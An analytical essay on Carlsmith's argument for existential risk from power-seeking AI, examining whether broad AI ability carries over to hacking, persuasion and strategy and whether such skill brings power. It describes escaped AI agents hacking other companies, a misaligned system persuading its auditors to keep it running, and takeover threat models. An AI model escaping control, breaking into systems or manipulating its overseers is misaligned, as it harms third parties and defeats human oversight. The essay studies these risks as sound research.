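The agent that is easy to please does better with the veto, and the agent that is hard to please does better with the boost. We can't tell which situation an agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no ranking of all situations by power can predict, for every pair, which one an agent is more likely to choose when we know almost nothing about its goals.

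On Tarsney's definitions, power is useful in some cases and there is no clear answer in others, so its usefulness is less of a tautology than Gallow's remark might suggest. This also matters for Carlsmith's definition, because if some kinds of power cannot be ranked, two people could reasonably disagree about whether a task grants "significant" power. Tarsney thinks the problem largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would tempt an agent with almost any goal. But premise 5 is about whether AI systems would ever have that chance.

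### Rewriting premise 1

The missing step in Carlsmith's argument is easier to examine if premise 1 uses a task-neutral definition of capability and is otherwise unchanged. The new premise might be that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build systems that plan and have strategic awareness, as Carlsmith defines these, and that match a well-educated adult across a broad list of mental abilities. The argument then needs a bridging premise that if people can build such systems, they can also build APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some power-granting tasks.

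The calculation also needs a probability that APS systems arrive without broadly capable ones. An example would be a planner that was excellent at hacking but very poor at most other things. With invented inputs, it might look like this.

| | Chance | Chance that APS systems are feasible in that case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad systems are feasible | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Broad systems are not feasible | 20% | 25% | 5% |
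| Total | | | 65% |

The total is the same 65% that Carlsmith gives premise 1, so the rest of the argument needs no changes and still comes to 5.1%. Rewriting a premise gives nobody a reason to become more or less worried, but it does let people see what they disagree about. The three forecasters below would all have accepted Carlsmith's 65%.

| Forecaster | Broad systems feasible | APS feasible if so | APS feasible if not | Total |
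|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 25% | 65% |
| B | 90% | 70% | 20% | 65% |
| C | 50% | 95% | 35% | 65% |

Suppose a company then builds a broad system at a price others can afford. Forecasters B and C, who had seemed to agree under Carlsmith's wording, now update by different amounts. B has learned very little and moves from 65% to 70%, while C, who thought that broad ability would almost certainly carry over to strategy and hacking, jumps to 95%.

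This bridge connects broad ability only to power-granting tasks. The further step from doing those tasks well to holding power over humanity was never part of premise 1 and still belongs to premise 5.

Adding the rewritten version's bridging premise to the original argument is an easy mistake that counts the same doubt twice. Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1 is already the probability of APS systems, so it includes the doubt about whether broad ability extends to power-granting tasks. Multiplying it by the bridging premise's 75% gives 49% for premise 1 and lowers the final estimate from 5.1% to 3.9%.

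A subtler version of the mistake is to count one reason twice. Suppose a reader expects AI-assisted defenders to make hacking much less useful. The reader lowers the bridging premise from 75% to 50% because hacking will no longer grant much power, then halves premise 5 from 40% to 20% because power-seeking systems will face good defences. The final estimate falls to 1.8%, whereas halving premise 5 alone would have given 2.6%. The words "in today's world" help avoid this if the reader takes them to mean the world of 2021. Better defences in 2050 then don't affect whether a system has advanced capability, and the reader should allow for them only in premise 5.

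The opposite mistake is to leave out the narrow systems and use only the first row, 80% × 75%. This lowers premise 1 to 60% and the final estimate to 4.7%, which hardly matters given how rough all these numbers are. The omission matters more for forecaster C, who expects many of the dangerous systems to be narrow. It would lower C's premise 1 from 65% to 47.5% and the final estimate from 5.1% to 3.8%.

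A forecaster who includes narrow systems should also check whether the credences for the later premises apply to them. If the chance of full disempowerment in premise 5 were 42% for broad systems and 16% for narrow ones, the weighted average would be 40%, assuming premises 2 to 4 were equally likely for both. Carlsmith's single figure could be an average of two figures that far apart.

Carlsmith warns that splitting an argument into more premises tends to push the total probability down, because people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. A reader who would give 90% to a single premise might also give 90% to each of three parts of it, and end up at 73%. But when premises are merged, a reader may not notice how many things have to be true. As a check, Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Anyone who uses the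 rewritten premise could make the same check by estimating the chance of APS systems directly and comparing the two answers.

### Arguments that state the step openly

Several authors already treat the step from capability to power as a separate claim. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* divides the case for concern into five claims. The first is that humans will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals. A later claim is that such systems could disempower humanity, which is kept separate from the earlier claim about whether they would try. Tarsney also gives the step its own premise, that a superhuman agent which valued power would pose catastrophic risks. One reason he offers is that such an agent would probably succeed in getting power and that its success would disempower humanity.

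Stating a premise does not provide evidence for it. Tarsney says that he is defending only the argument's claim about how useful power is, and that he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

Shortening a clear statement can also make it less clear. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, describes highly capable systems as able to perform "many important tasks at or above human level", and lists permanent human disempowerment as a separate claim. This is close to the rewritten premise, as long as "important" doesn't just mean "important for gaining power". But Hadshar's one-line summary of the same preconditions is that some AI systems will be "sufficiently capable to pose an existential risk". Anyone who accepts that summary has accepted much of the conclusion before hearing anything about misalignment or power-seeking. The summary is therefore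 more open to the charge of begging the question than Carlsmith's definition is.

The fullest separation of capability from power is in Levinstein and Rushing's *Robustness and Resource Control* (2023), which sets out an "Ur-argument" for existential risk from AI. Its first premise, Intelligence, is that people could build AI systems that have goals and are smarter than humans. Another premise, Capability, is that such systems would be extremely effective at pursuing their goals. Superiority, which follows premises about power-seeking, safeguards and incentives, is that it would be extraordinarily difficult to stop these systems from gaining power and harming humanity.

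This argument makes three claims that can be disputed separately, whereas Carlsmith has one definition and premise 5. Someone could accept Intelligence and deny Capability, because a brilliant system with no money and no body might achieve very little. Levinstein and Rushing themselves point out that a system's plans depend on what it starts with besides intelligence, such as access to the internet. Someone could also accept Capability and deny Superiority, because extremely effective systems might still face equally effective ones working for humans. But if "smarter" means better at achieving goals, as in Patel's definition of intelligence, then Capability adds almost nothing to Intelligence, and the two are effectively one premise.

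Levinstein and Rushing also distinguish three meanings of "power":

- *Resource control* is the ability to direct things that matter to humanity, including money, materials and other people's decisions.
- *Goal-robust power* is being well placed to achieve a particular goal even if circumstances change.
- *Goal-agnostic power* is being likely, as far as an observer can tell, to achieve whatever one's goal turns out to be.

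Goal-robust power and control of resources can differ even in ordinary cases. The president of the United States controls enormous resources, but holding that office would hinder someone who wanted to play professional baseball. Levinstein and Rushing argue that an AI with goals would predictably seek goal-robust power. They are much less sure that it would seek control of resources, which is the kind of power that matters most for humanity's survival. They estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that poses an existential threat.

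Carlsmith's account of power, as whatever helps many agents with many goals, is closest to the goal-agnostic sense. Disempowerment in premise 5 is mostly about control of resources. A reader who takes "power" to mean the same thing throughout may therefore think that premise 1 supports premise 5 more strongly than it does. This fault is called *equivocation*, and it is almost the reverse of circularity. A circular argument assumes its conclusion in a premise, whereas these two premises differ in meaning more than the shared word suggests. To avoid equivocation, a defender of Carlsmith's argument would have to show that the tasks on his list lead to control over the things people depend on, such as food, energy and weapons, and that AI systems could keep that control when people tried to take it back.

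## Whether general ability carries over to tasks that grant power

The rewritten version of Carlsmith's first premise needs a reason to think that broad mental ability would extend to hacking, strategy, persuasion or other tasks on his list. Whether skill at those tasks would bring power is a separate question. The philosopher David Chalmers faced a similar gap in an argument about machines that design better machines, and stated the argument without defining intelligence.

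### Chalmers's two capacities

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) begins with the usual argument that a machine more intelligent than any human would be better than humans at designing machines, and so could design one more intelligent than itself. Repeating this step would eventually produce machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument assumes that intelligence is a single property and that it can be compared between people and machines. Chalmers notes that many people doubt both assumptions.

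His second version replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is *self-amplifying*, meaning that any increase in G comes with at least a proportional increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is another capacity we care about that rises with G. For example, G might be programming ability and H a particular kind of reasoning. If people can create systems with more G than they have, G will keep growing with each generation unless something prevents it, and H will grow too. If each generation had 20% more G than the last, a hundredfold increase would take 26 generations.

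Chalmers defines two ways in which G can "track" H:

- G *strictly* tracks H if a system with more G always has more H in at least the same proportion. Doubling G at least doubles H.
- G *loosely* tracks H if, for any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds it.

If hacking skill rises with the square root of programming ability, a system that becomes four times better at programming becomes only twice as good at hacking. Hacking skill then tracks programming ability loosely but not strictly. If hacking skill instead levels off at some ceiling, however good the programming, it doesn't track programming ability even loosely.

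The argument requires only that H loosely track G. Inferring performance on Carlsmith's tasks from broad ability requires even less, because hacking skill could level off and still satisfy his definition, provided it did so above the level of the best human hackers. But loose tracking doesn't establish how much G is enough, which matters because Carlsmith's premise has a deadline of 2070.

The claim that general ability (G) carries over to tasks that grant power also does not require G to amplify itself, since people could raise it through ordinary research. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and Bostrom rely on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Even if he is right, this claim would be unaffected.

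This approach turns a question of definition into one of correlation. Nobody can object that programming ability contains skill at hacking or warfare by definition. A sceptic has to say instead that the two do not rise together, and researchers can look for evidence. Chalmers's examples of capacities we might care about include doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world and being happy. For each, he says, it is "a substantive question" whether it goes with a self-amplifying capacity, and he finds this more plausible for science than for happiness. (Taking over the world also depends on who is resisting, so hacking or planning a campaign would be a better choice of H here.)

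The same question arises if we use the word "intelligence." Chalmers points out that a measure of intelligence might correlate strongly with calculation but weakly with wisdom, and that correlations found in humans might not hold in machines.

He also gives two reasons why the required correlation is weaker than it first seems. It has to hold only in some type of system that people can build, such as one kind of architecture. And G does not have to correlate with H directly if it correlates with the ability to create systems that have H. An AI that was brilliant at programming but hopeless at persuasion might write another program that was persuasive. Chalmers calls the extent of these correlations an open question but suspects that enough capacities will rise together to make the result interesting.

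### One factor behind many tests

AI developers and researchers compare models on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test problems. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme accounts of how benchmark scores might be related. In the first, every benchmark measures a separate ability, so a model's skill at mathematics doesn't predict how well it follows instructions. In the second, a single general ability explains everything the benchmarks have in common.

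Researchers use factor analysis or a related method, principal component analysis, to see which is closer to the truth. Both find a weighted combination of models' test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between the models. If every model that was 10% better at one test was also 10% better at the rest, one combination would capture all of the differences. If there were ten unrelated tests and plenty of models, the best combination would capture little more than a tenth of them.

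According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Burnell and colleagues were the first to apply this kind of analysis to language models, in 2023. In a sample of 29 models, they found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension explained the most variance, 33% of what the tests shared, and correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a more dominant factor, which they named "artificial general ability" and which accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores. They also found a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

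Two papers from 2026 report higher figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* tested 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* examined only a snapshot of frontier models, and the first component still accounted for 79.4%. The restriction to frontier models matters because a sample that mixes very weak models with very strong ones will show high correlations between almost any two skills.

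The highest figure, 90%, comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which puts the usual figure for human mental tests at 40–60%. The 90% is based on 19 models and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, short programming problems and graduate science. The same paper found a correlation of only 0.04 between the programming test and a harder test of general knowledge. The harder test was not among the five benchmarks, so the 90% could not reflect this weak correlation. The 0.04 may come from very few models, since the paper included pairs of tests with as few as five models in common.

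When a factor accounts for 75% of the variance in a test, predictions based on it have typical errors half as large as those from always guessing the average score. That is a big improvement, but an individual model could still be much better at hacking than its general score suggests.

The research institute Epoch AI relies on the shared factor in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which shows the score to expect from a model at each level of general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gives each model one number and finds that it predicts scores well, but notes that a single number cannot fully describe a model. It cites a 2025 analysis by Burnham of mostly the same data, which found a second component called "Claudiness". Models high in Claudiness, many of them versions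 of Anthropic's Claude, were strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics.

### Shared skill or shared effort

A correlation between two skills across models does not show that training a model in one would improve the other. Richer developers have more computing power, data and staff, and can use them to improve both skills at once.

Suppose three developers have training budgets of 10, 20 and 40, and each spends half on mathematics and half on hacking. Suppose also that training in one never improves the other, and that a model's score in each equals the amount spent on it. The models then score 5, 10 and 20 in both, so the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated. If a fourth developer spent a budget of 40 entirely on mathematics, its model would score 40 in mathematics and zero in hacking.

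Factor analysis cannot distinguish this case from one in which a single underlying ability drives both scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* points out a different weakness. If scores on all ten benchmarks rise and fall together, that may be because the benchmarks test much the same thing. The factor would then be little evidence about abilities that none of them tests.

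The difference between shared skill and shared effort matters little for the bridging premise, because Carlsmith's argument depends little on why a machine is good at hacking, and companies have commercial reasons to train models in many skills at once. But the difference matters to a company that wants a broadly able model without hacking skill, because the company needs to know whether leaving out hacking training would work. The best way to find out is to train a model without it and test whether the model can hack.

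### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot did something close to this in October 2026. Its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download the trained model and run it. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training. It also trained a version that kept this material. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives both versions' scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

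| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the hacking material removed | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The uncut version scored 57 percentage points higher than K3, and the released version scored 48 points higher. About five-sixths of the improvement remained after the cuts, which suggests most of it came from training in other things. Near the top of a scale, though, a few points can represent a large difference in skill. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Measured on the kind of S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, a little under three-quarters of the improvement remained.

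The other training was extensive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more *post-training*, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. Moonshot trained it on hundreds of kinds of task together and reports consistent gains in every one. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding projects, the score rose from about 56% to 61%. The hacking score rose far more, although percentage points on different tests are hard to compare.

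Z.ai, another Chinese developer, reported something similar two months earlier. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai's announcement attributed every gain in its model GLM-5.3 to post-training on the same base as the previous version, and called the model's new cyber capabilities "emergent". The word suggests that hacking skill was a by-product of training for coding, though the announcement describes no version trained without hacking material.

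Moonshot's comparison is better evidence of carry-over than any factor analysis, because Moonshot changed part of the training and observed the result. It still does not show that a model with no training in hacking would learn to hack. K3.1 Pro started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, so the cuts could not remove whatever K3 had learned. A filter can also miss hacking material, and ordinary programming training teaches a model to find bugs. Finding a bug is much of the work of exploiting one, so hacking is probably among the easiest of Carlsmith's tasks for a good programmer to learn. The result is evidence that coding ability carries over to hacking, but little evidence that it carries over to persuasion or military strategy.

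### How far open-weight models trail

A second comparison is based on how far open-weight models trail *closed* ones, which people can use only through the developer. If hacking skill followed general ability, open-weight models should be equally far behind on both.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the general ability of open-weight and closed models using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 93 days earlier.

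Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI compared models' hacking ability using a version of Epoch's index built from cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model, scored 160 in October, between a closed model from March (157) and one from April (162), so it was six to seven months behind the closed models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

The two figures measure different skills, and they also come from different organisations, on different dates, and cover different models. Epoch AI made its comparison before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, and a model that much better at hacking than K3 might have narrowed the gap.

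The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the model did not change over the following month. Measuring GLM-5.3's lag at Z.ai's announcement in mid-August would similarly shorten it by about two months. Measured in this fairer way, the lags are about two months for general ability and four to five months for hacking.

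Other measurements support the same conclusion. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months on its own index of general ability in the first part of 2026. Its *Open-weight models* lists an earlier general estimate and a test of visual reasoning. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested hacking separately, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results for two periods.

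| When | What the tests covered | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | Hacking | AISI | 6–10 months |
| October 2025 | General ability | Epoch AI | About 3 months |
| January to May 2026 | General ability | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Mid-2026 | Hacking | AISI | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly, from photographs | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
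| December 2026 | General ability | Raschka | About 3 months |

The hacking lag was at least as long as the general lag in both years, so a general score does not fully determine how well a model can hack. Kimi K3 was an extreme case. It was 95 days behind at release on Raschka's general measure, but The Decoder reported that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks when the British institute and its American counterpart tested it. A forecaster who knew only its general score would have overestimated its hacking ability.

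The news site's headline suggests that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, may explain the shortfall. A model trained this way might copy the skills users most often ask for and learn less of the others. If so, the shortfall is better evidence of how K3's developer trained it than of any natural separation between hacking and general ability.

Open-weight models have a longer lag at hacking, but they were also about seven months behind at working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs, a skill that confers little power. The extra lag at hacking may therefore reflect the ordinary unevenness of AI systems more than anything special about tasks that grant power.

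There is also evidence here that hacking ability depends on general ability. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones at hacking within a year. If the two abilities were unrelated, one would expect some open-weight models to be years behind at hacking and others to be ahead of every closed model. In October the same two closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also had the top scores on both of Epoch AI's indices. A delay of a few extra months hardly matters to an argument about what people will be able to build by 2070, but it matters much more to a defender who needs to know which models attackers can download this winter.

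### Strategy and judgement

Hacking is easy to test because an exploit either works or fails. Political strategy is harder to test because it may take years to succeed, and nobody can rerun an election to see whether another strategy would have done better. Benchmarks therefore contain few such tasks, and developers find it harder to train models on them for much the same reason. As a result, a general score may be least informative about the skills that are hardest to check.

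Epoch AI has come a little closer to testing strategic judgement. It gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, with roughly the context a new employee would get, one attempt at each task and no human help. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and fell short on tasks that needed broader judgement, such as designing an informative experiment or interpreting the results. No model reliably met the institute's standards. Military and political strategists need this broader judgement all the time, usually while an opponent is trying to mislead them. However, 11 tasks from one research institute are a small sample.

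Games offer larger samples and clearer scores. In *Slay the Spire*, a player builds a deck of cards and must plan well ahead over a long series of battles. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of attempts at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, Mantell and Stewart report win rates of 20% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for GPT-6 Astra, while the other models they list won almost no games. Top human players win an estimated 85%.

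The models' progress at the game fits the idea that planning improves with general ability. But Carlsmith's standard is the performance of the best humans, and a correlation cannot show that a system has met it. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 on a general index and 10, 20 and 30 at strategy, where the best human scores 80. General ability predicts strategic skill perfectly, yet all three models would lose to the human. If the trend stayed linear, a model would need a general score above 190 to win, and nobody would know in advance whether the trend would hold.

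To meet Carlsmith's standard, a system has to beat the best humans on only "some set" of power-granting tasks. Suppose a forecaster thinks a broadly able system would have a 50% chance of beating them at hacking, and a 30% chance each at strategy and persuasion. If these chances are independent, the system has about a 75% chance of beating them at one or more (1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the skills are so closely correlated that a system that beats them at strategy or persuasion always beats them at hacking too, the chance is only 50%.

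If the chance of success at each task is held fixed, strong correlation between the skills therefore makes a broad system less likely to meet the definition, but makes a system that does meet it more likely to have several of the skills. The chance of having all three is 4.5% (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3) if the skills are independent and 30% if they overlap as much as possible. This matters for premise 5 because a machine that can break into a bank's computers but cannot plan or persuade has fewer ways to keep what it takes.

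## Whether outperforming people at these tasks brings power

The phrase "tasks that grant significant power" implies that doing such a task well brings somebody power, but that may not be whoever did the work. For example, a machine that breaks into a bank but cannot keep the money has gained very little. Since 2025, researchers, weather forecasters and regulators have compared several AI systems with skilled people at real or realistic work, so it is possible to check who gained what.

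### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Persuasion is the task on Carlsmith's list with the most direct comparison between AI and people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human who wanted to change their mind, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

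The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved it, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
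| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Before the debaters' second attempt, the researchers let them practise against the AI and showed them what it would have written in their place. The debaters then made about 50% more factual claims, but their one-point improvement could easily have been due to chance.

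AI systems therefore already outperform some of the best humans at one form of persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments make this prediction seem less likely to hold, but they don't refute it, because changing one's mind about a policy isn't acting against one's interests.

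The lead came largely from speed. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims was a better predictor of a conversation's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. A forum that limited message length might therefore remove most of the AI's advantage without making it less skilled.

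In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, participants gave an average of 6.6 pence more after talking to a professional canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to an AI. Over 1,528 conversations, the AI's effect comes to about £325 in extra donations. Although the AI was better at fundraising than the professionals, all of this money went to the charity, and the AI had no claim to it and no say in how it was spent.

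Most of the effects did not last. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

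Hackenburg and colleagues say it is hard to predict who will benefit. Influence could go to rich organisations that can deploy the best systems, or to the companies that supply the systems and decide which positions the systems argue for. If the systems become cheap, small charities and activists might gain instead. In all these cases the power goes to people, not to the AI systems that premise 5 is about.

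### Getting people to listen

Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, but a political campaign usually has to get people's attention before it can argue with them. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) therefore divide persuasion into two steps: a voter has to receive a message and then accept it.

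Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared covert persuasion with open persuasion. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

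The open conversation looks far more powerful, but users can decline it. On these figures, an open campaign would need about one user in 21 to take part to move average opinion as much as a covert campaign that reached everyone. The covert method doesn't need users to agree to take part, but it requires control of the chatbot, and the company that runs the chatbot has most of that control.

A shift of one point can still matter. Suppose 40% of voters use such a chatbot and 1% of those users change sides on a referendum. That is 0.4% of all voters, enough to reduce the winning side's lead by 0.8 points. It would change the result only if the vote was already very close, and the company would risk being found out.

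Money can also make up for a lack of skill. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention or shifting a view they already hold. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million could persuade 10,000 voters with traditional methods, or about 13,000 to 21,000 with chatbots. A rival with $2.1 million could match even the higher figure without AI.

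Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence outside experiments of the effects one might expect by now if every campaign and intelligence agency can use systems that persuade better than experts. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, likewise concludes that AI probably does not out-persuade professionals outside the lab, but warns that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

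The missing results are hard to interpret because successful persuasion by opposing sides can cancel out. If two parties use equally good systems and each wins over the same number of the other's voters, the vote totals are the same as if neither system had worked.

AI can probably change more than what people tell researchers. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg and several of the same colleagues found sizable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes. But the conversations that change people's opinions may not be the ones that get them to act.

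Attention is a much smaller obstacle when an AI system tries to persuade its own overseers, which is the case that matters most for Carlsmith's argument. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned system could use persuasion to influence the people who audit it. Auditors have to read the system's messages as part of their job. The system also doesn't need to persuade millions of people if only a handful decide whether it stays switched on. The weak effects of covert persuasion on the public therefore give little reason to think the effects on overseers would be weak, although overseers who expect manipulation may be harder to persuade than survey volunteers.

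### Better forecasts, the same forecasters

Strategists and investors depend on forecasting, though it is not on Carlsmith's list. Hurricane forecasts are a good test because anyone can later check them against the storm's path. A Google DeepMind weather model competes with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center.

Up to 6 September 2026, the model forecast storms' paths more accurately than the center did, by as much as 30% at five days ahead, the meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The model had beaten the official forecasts at most ranges for the second year in a row. It forecast storms' strength only about as well as the center did.

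The center kept the decision partly because a model's forecast can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours, while officials who order evacuations need one that changes gradually. The center's forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy for that consistency. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors overall, but its forecasts shifted erratically. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, judged that the official forecast had shown the right path sooner.

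The model outperforms people at predicting a storm's path, but it does not clearly outperform them at producing a forecast that officials can act on. Carlsmith's definition leaves open which of these is the task. If the task included everything the user needs, "outperforming the best humans" would be a higher standard, and meeting it would be better evidence that the system would gain authority.

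Many people gained from DeepMind's model. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first showed Hurricane Isaias heading towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's showed it heading from the start towards the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. An extra day gives everyone in a storm's path more options, which is power in Carlsmith's sense, and it takes nothing from anyone else. Google gained too, since it has an agreement to work with the center on future models.

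The model has also gained some influence, though no authority. In 2026 the center added it to some of its forecasters' *consensus aids*, which combine several models into one forecast. Suppose the model has a weight of one third in such a blend. If it shifts its forecast of a storm's path 90 miles west and the other models' forecasts don't change, the blend shifts 30 miles west. Forecasters can still ignore the blend, but they now start from a different forecast. As far as anyone knows, the model has no goals beyond its forecasts, so this influence doesn't help it pursue anything.

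### Permission to prescribe

In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI program from Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages.

| Stage | Who decides | How physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians | Both approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients | The program | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
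| After that | The program | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

The program may be no better at treating acne in the third stage than it was in the first. In Morriss's terms, it would then have the same ability throughout but gain ableness when the state removes a restriction. Skill still matters, because the program has to demonstrate it to move up a stage, which requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

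Measuring how often a program agrees with physicians doesn't show whether it outperforms them. Suppose physicians choose the best treatment for 93% of patients and a program chooses it for all of them. The two agree 93% of the time, so the better program fails the test, while a program that copied all the physicians' mistakes would pass with 100%. The rule is sensible when nobody can tell immediately which treatment was best, but it rewards a program for resembling doctors and could hold back one that surpassed them.

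Utah has also limited what the authority covers. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the company's exemption to 12 months and to the services in its proposal. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. The company, not the program, can sell treatment from $4.99 a month, and the program owns nothing.

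An earlier pilot shows that permission to act alone can come slowly, even for an AI with a good record. Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, but a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. Drug Topics (2026) reported that even when the AI later decides alone, Doctronic will list one of its physicians as the prescriber.

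In April, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the board's letter. The same month, Utah approved another pilot, in which the company Legion Health uses AI to renew psychiatric medication. By October, the state had gone further and let Nolla's program issue new prescriptions.

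Superior performance does not explain this expansion. The programs belong to different companies, so Nolla's did not gain its authority through Doctronic's record, and in the spring the state had said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Nolla argued for its program on the grounds that patients wait a long time for dermatologists and pay a lot to see them. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reported that up to 500,000 people in the second pilot's state lack adequate access to mental health care. People may give an AI system authority because it is cheap and available, even if it is no better than the professionals. Carlsmith's definition doesn't capture this route to power because its standard is the best humans.

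### Access without permission

Hacking differs from the other cases because success at it can mean getting something without the owner's consent. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, AI agents that had broken loose within OpenAI hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Access to someone else's computers is a resource, so the agents gained some power in Carlsmith's sense, without anyone deciding that they deserved it. This is the clearest of the cases in which doing well at a power-granting task gave power to whoever did it. But gaining access is far short of keeping it against determined opposition, and even further short of disempowering anyone permanently.

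### What intelligence brings people

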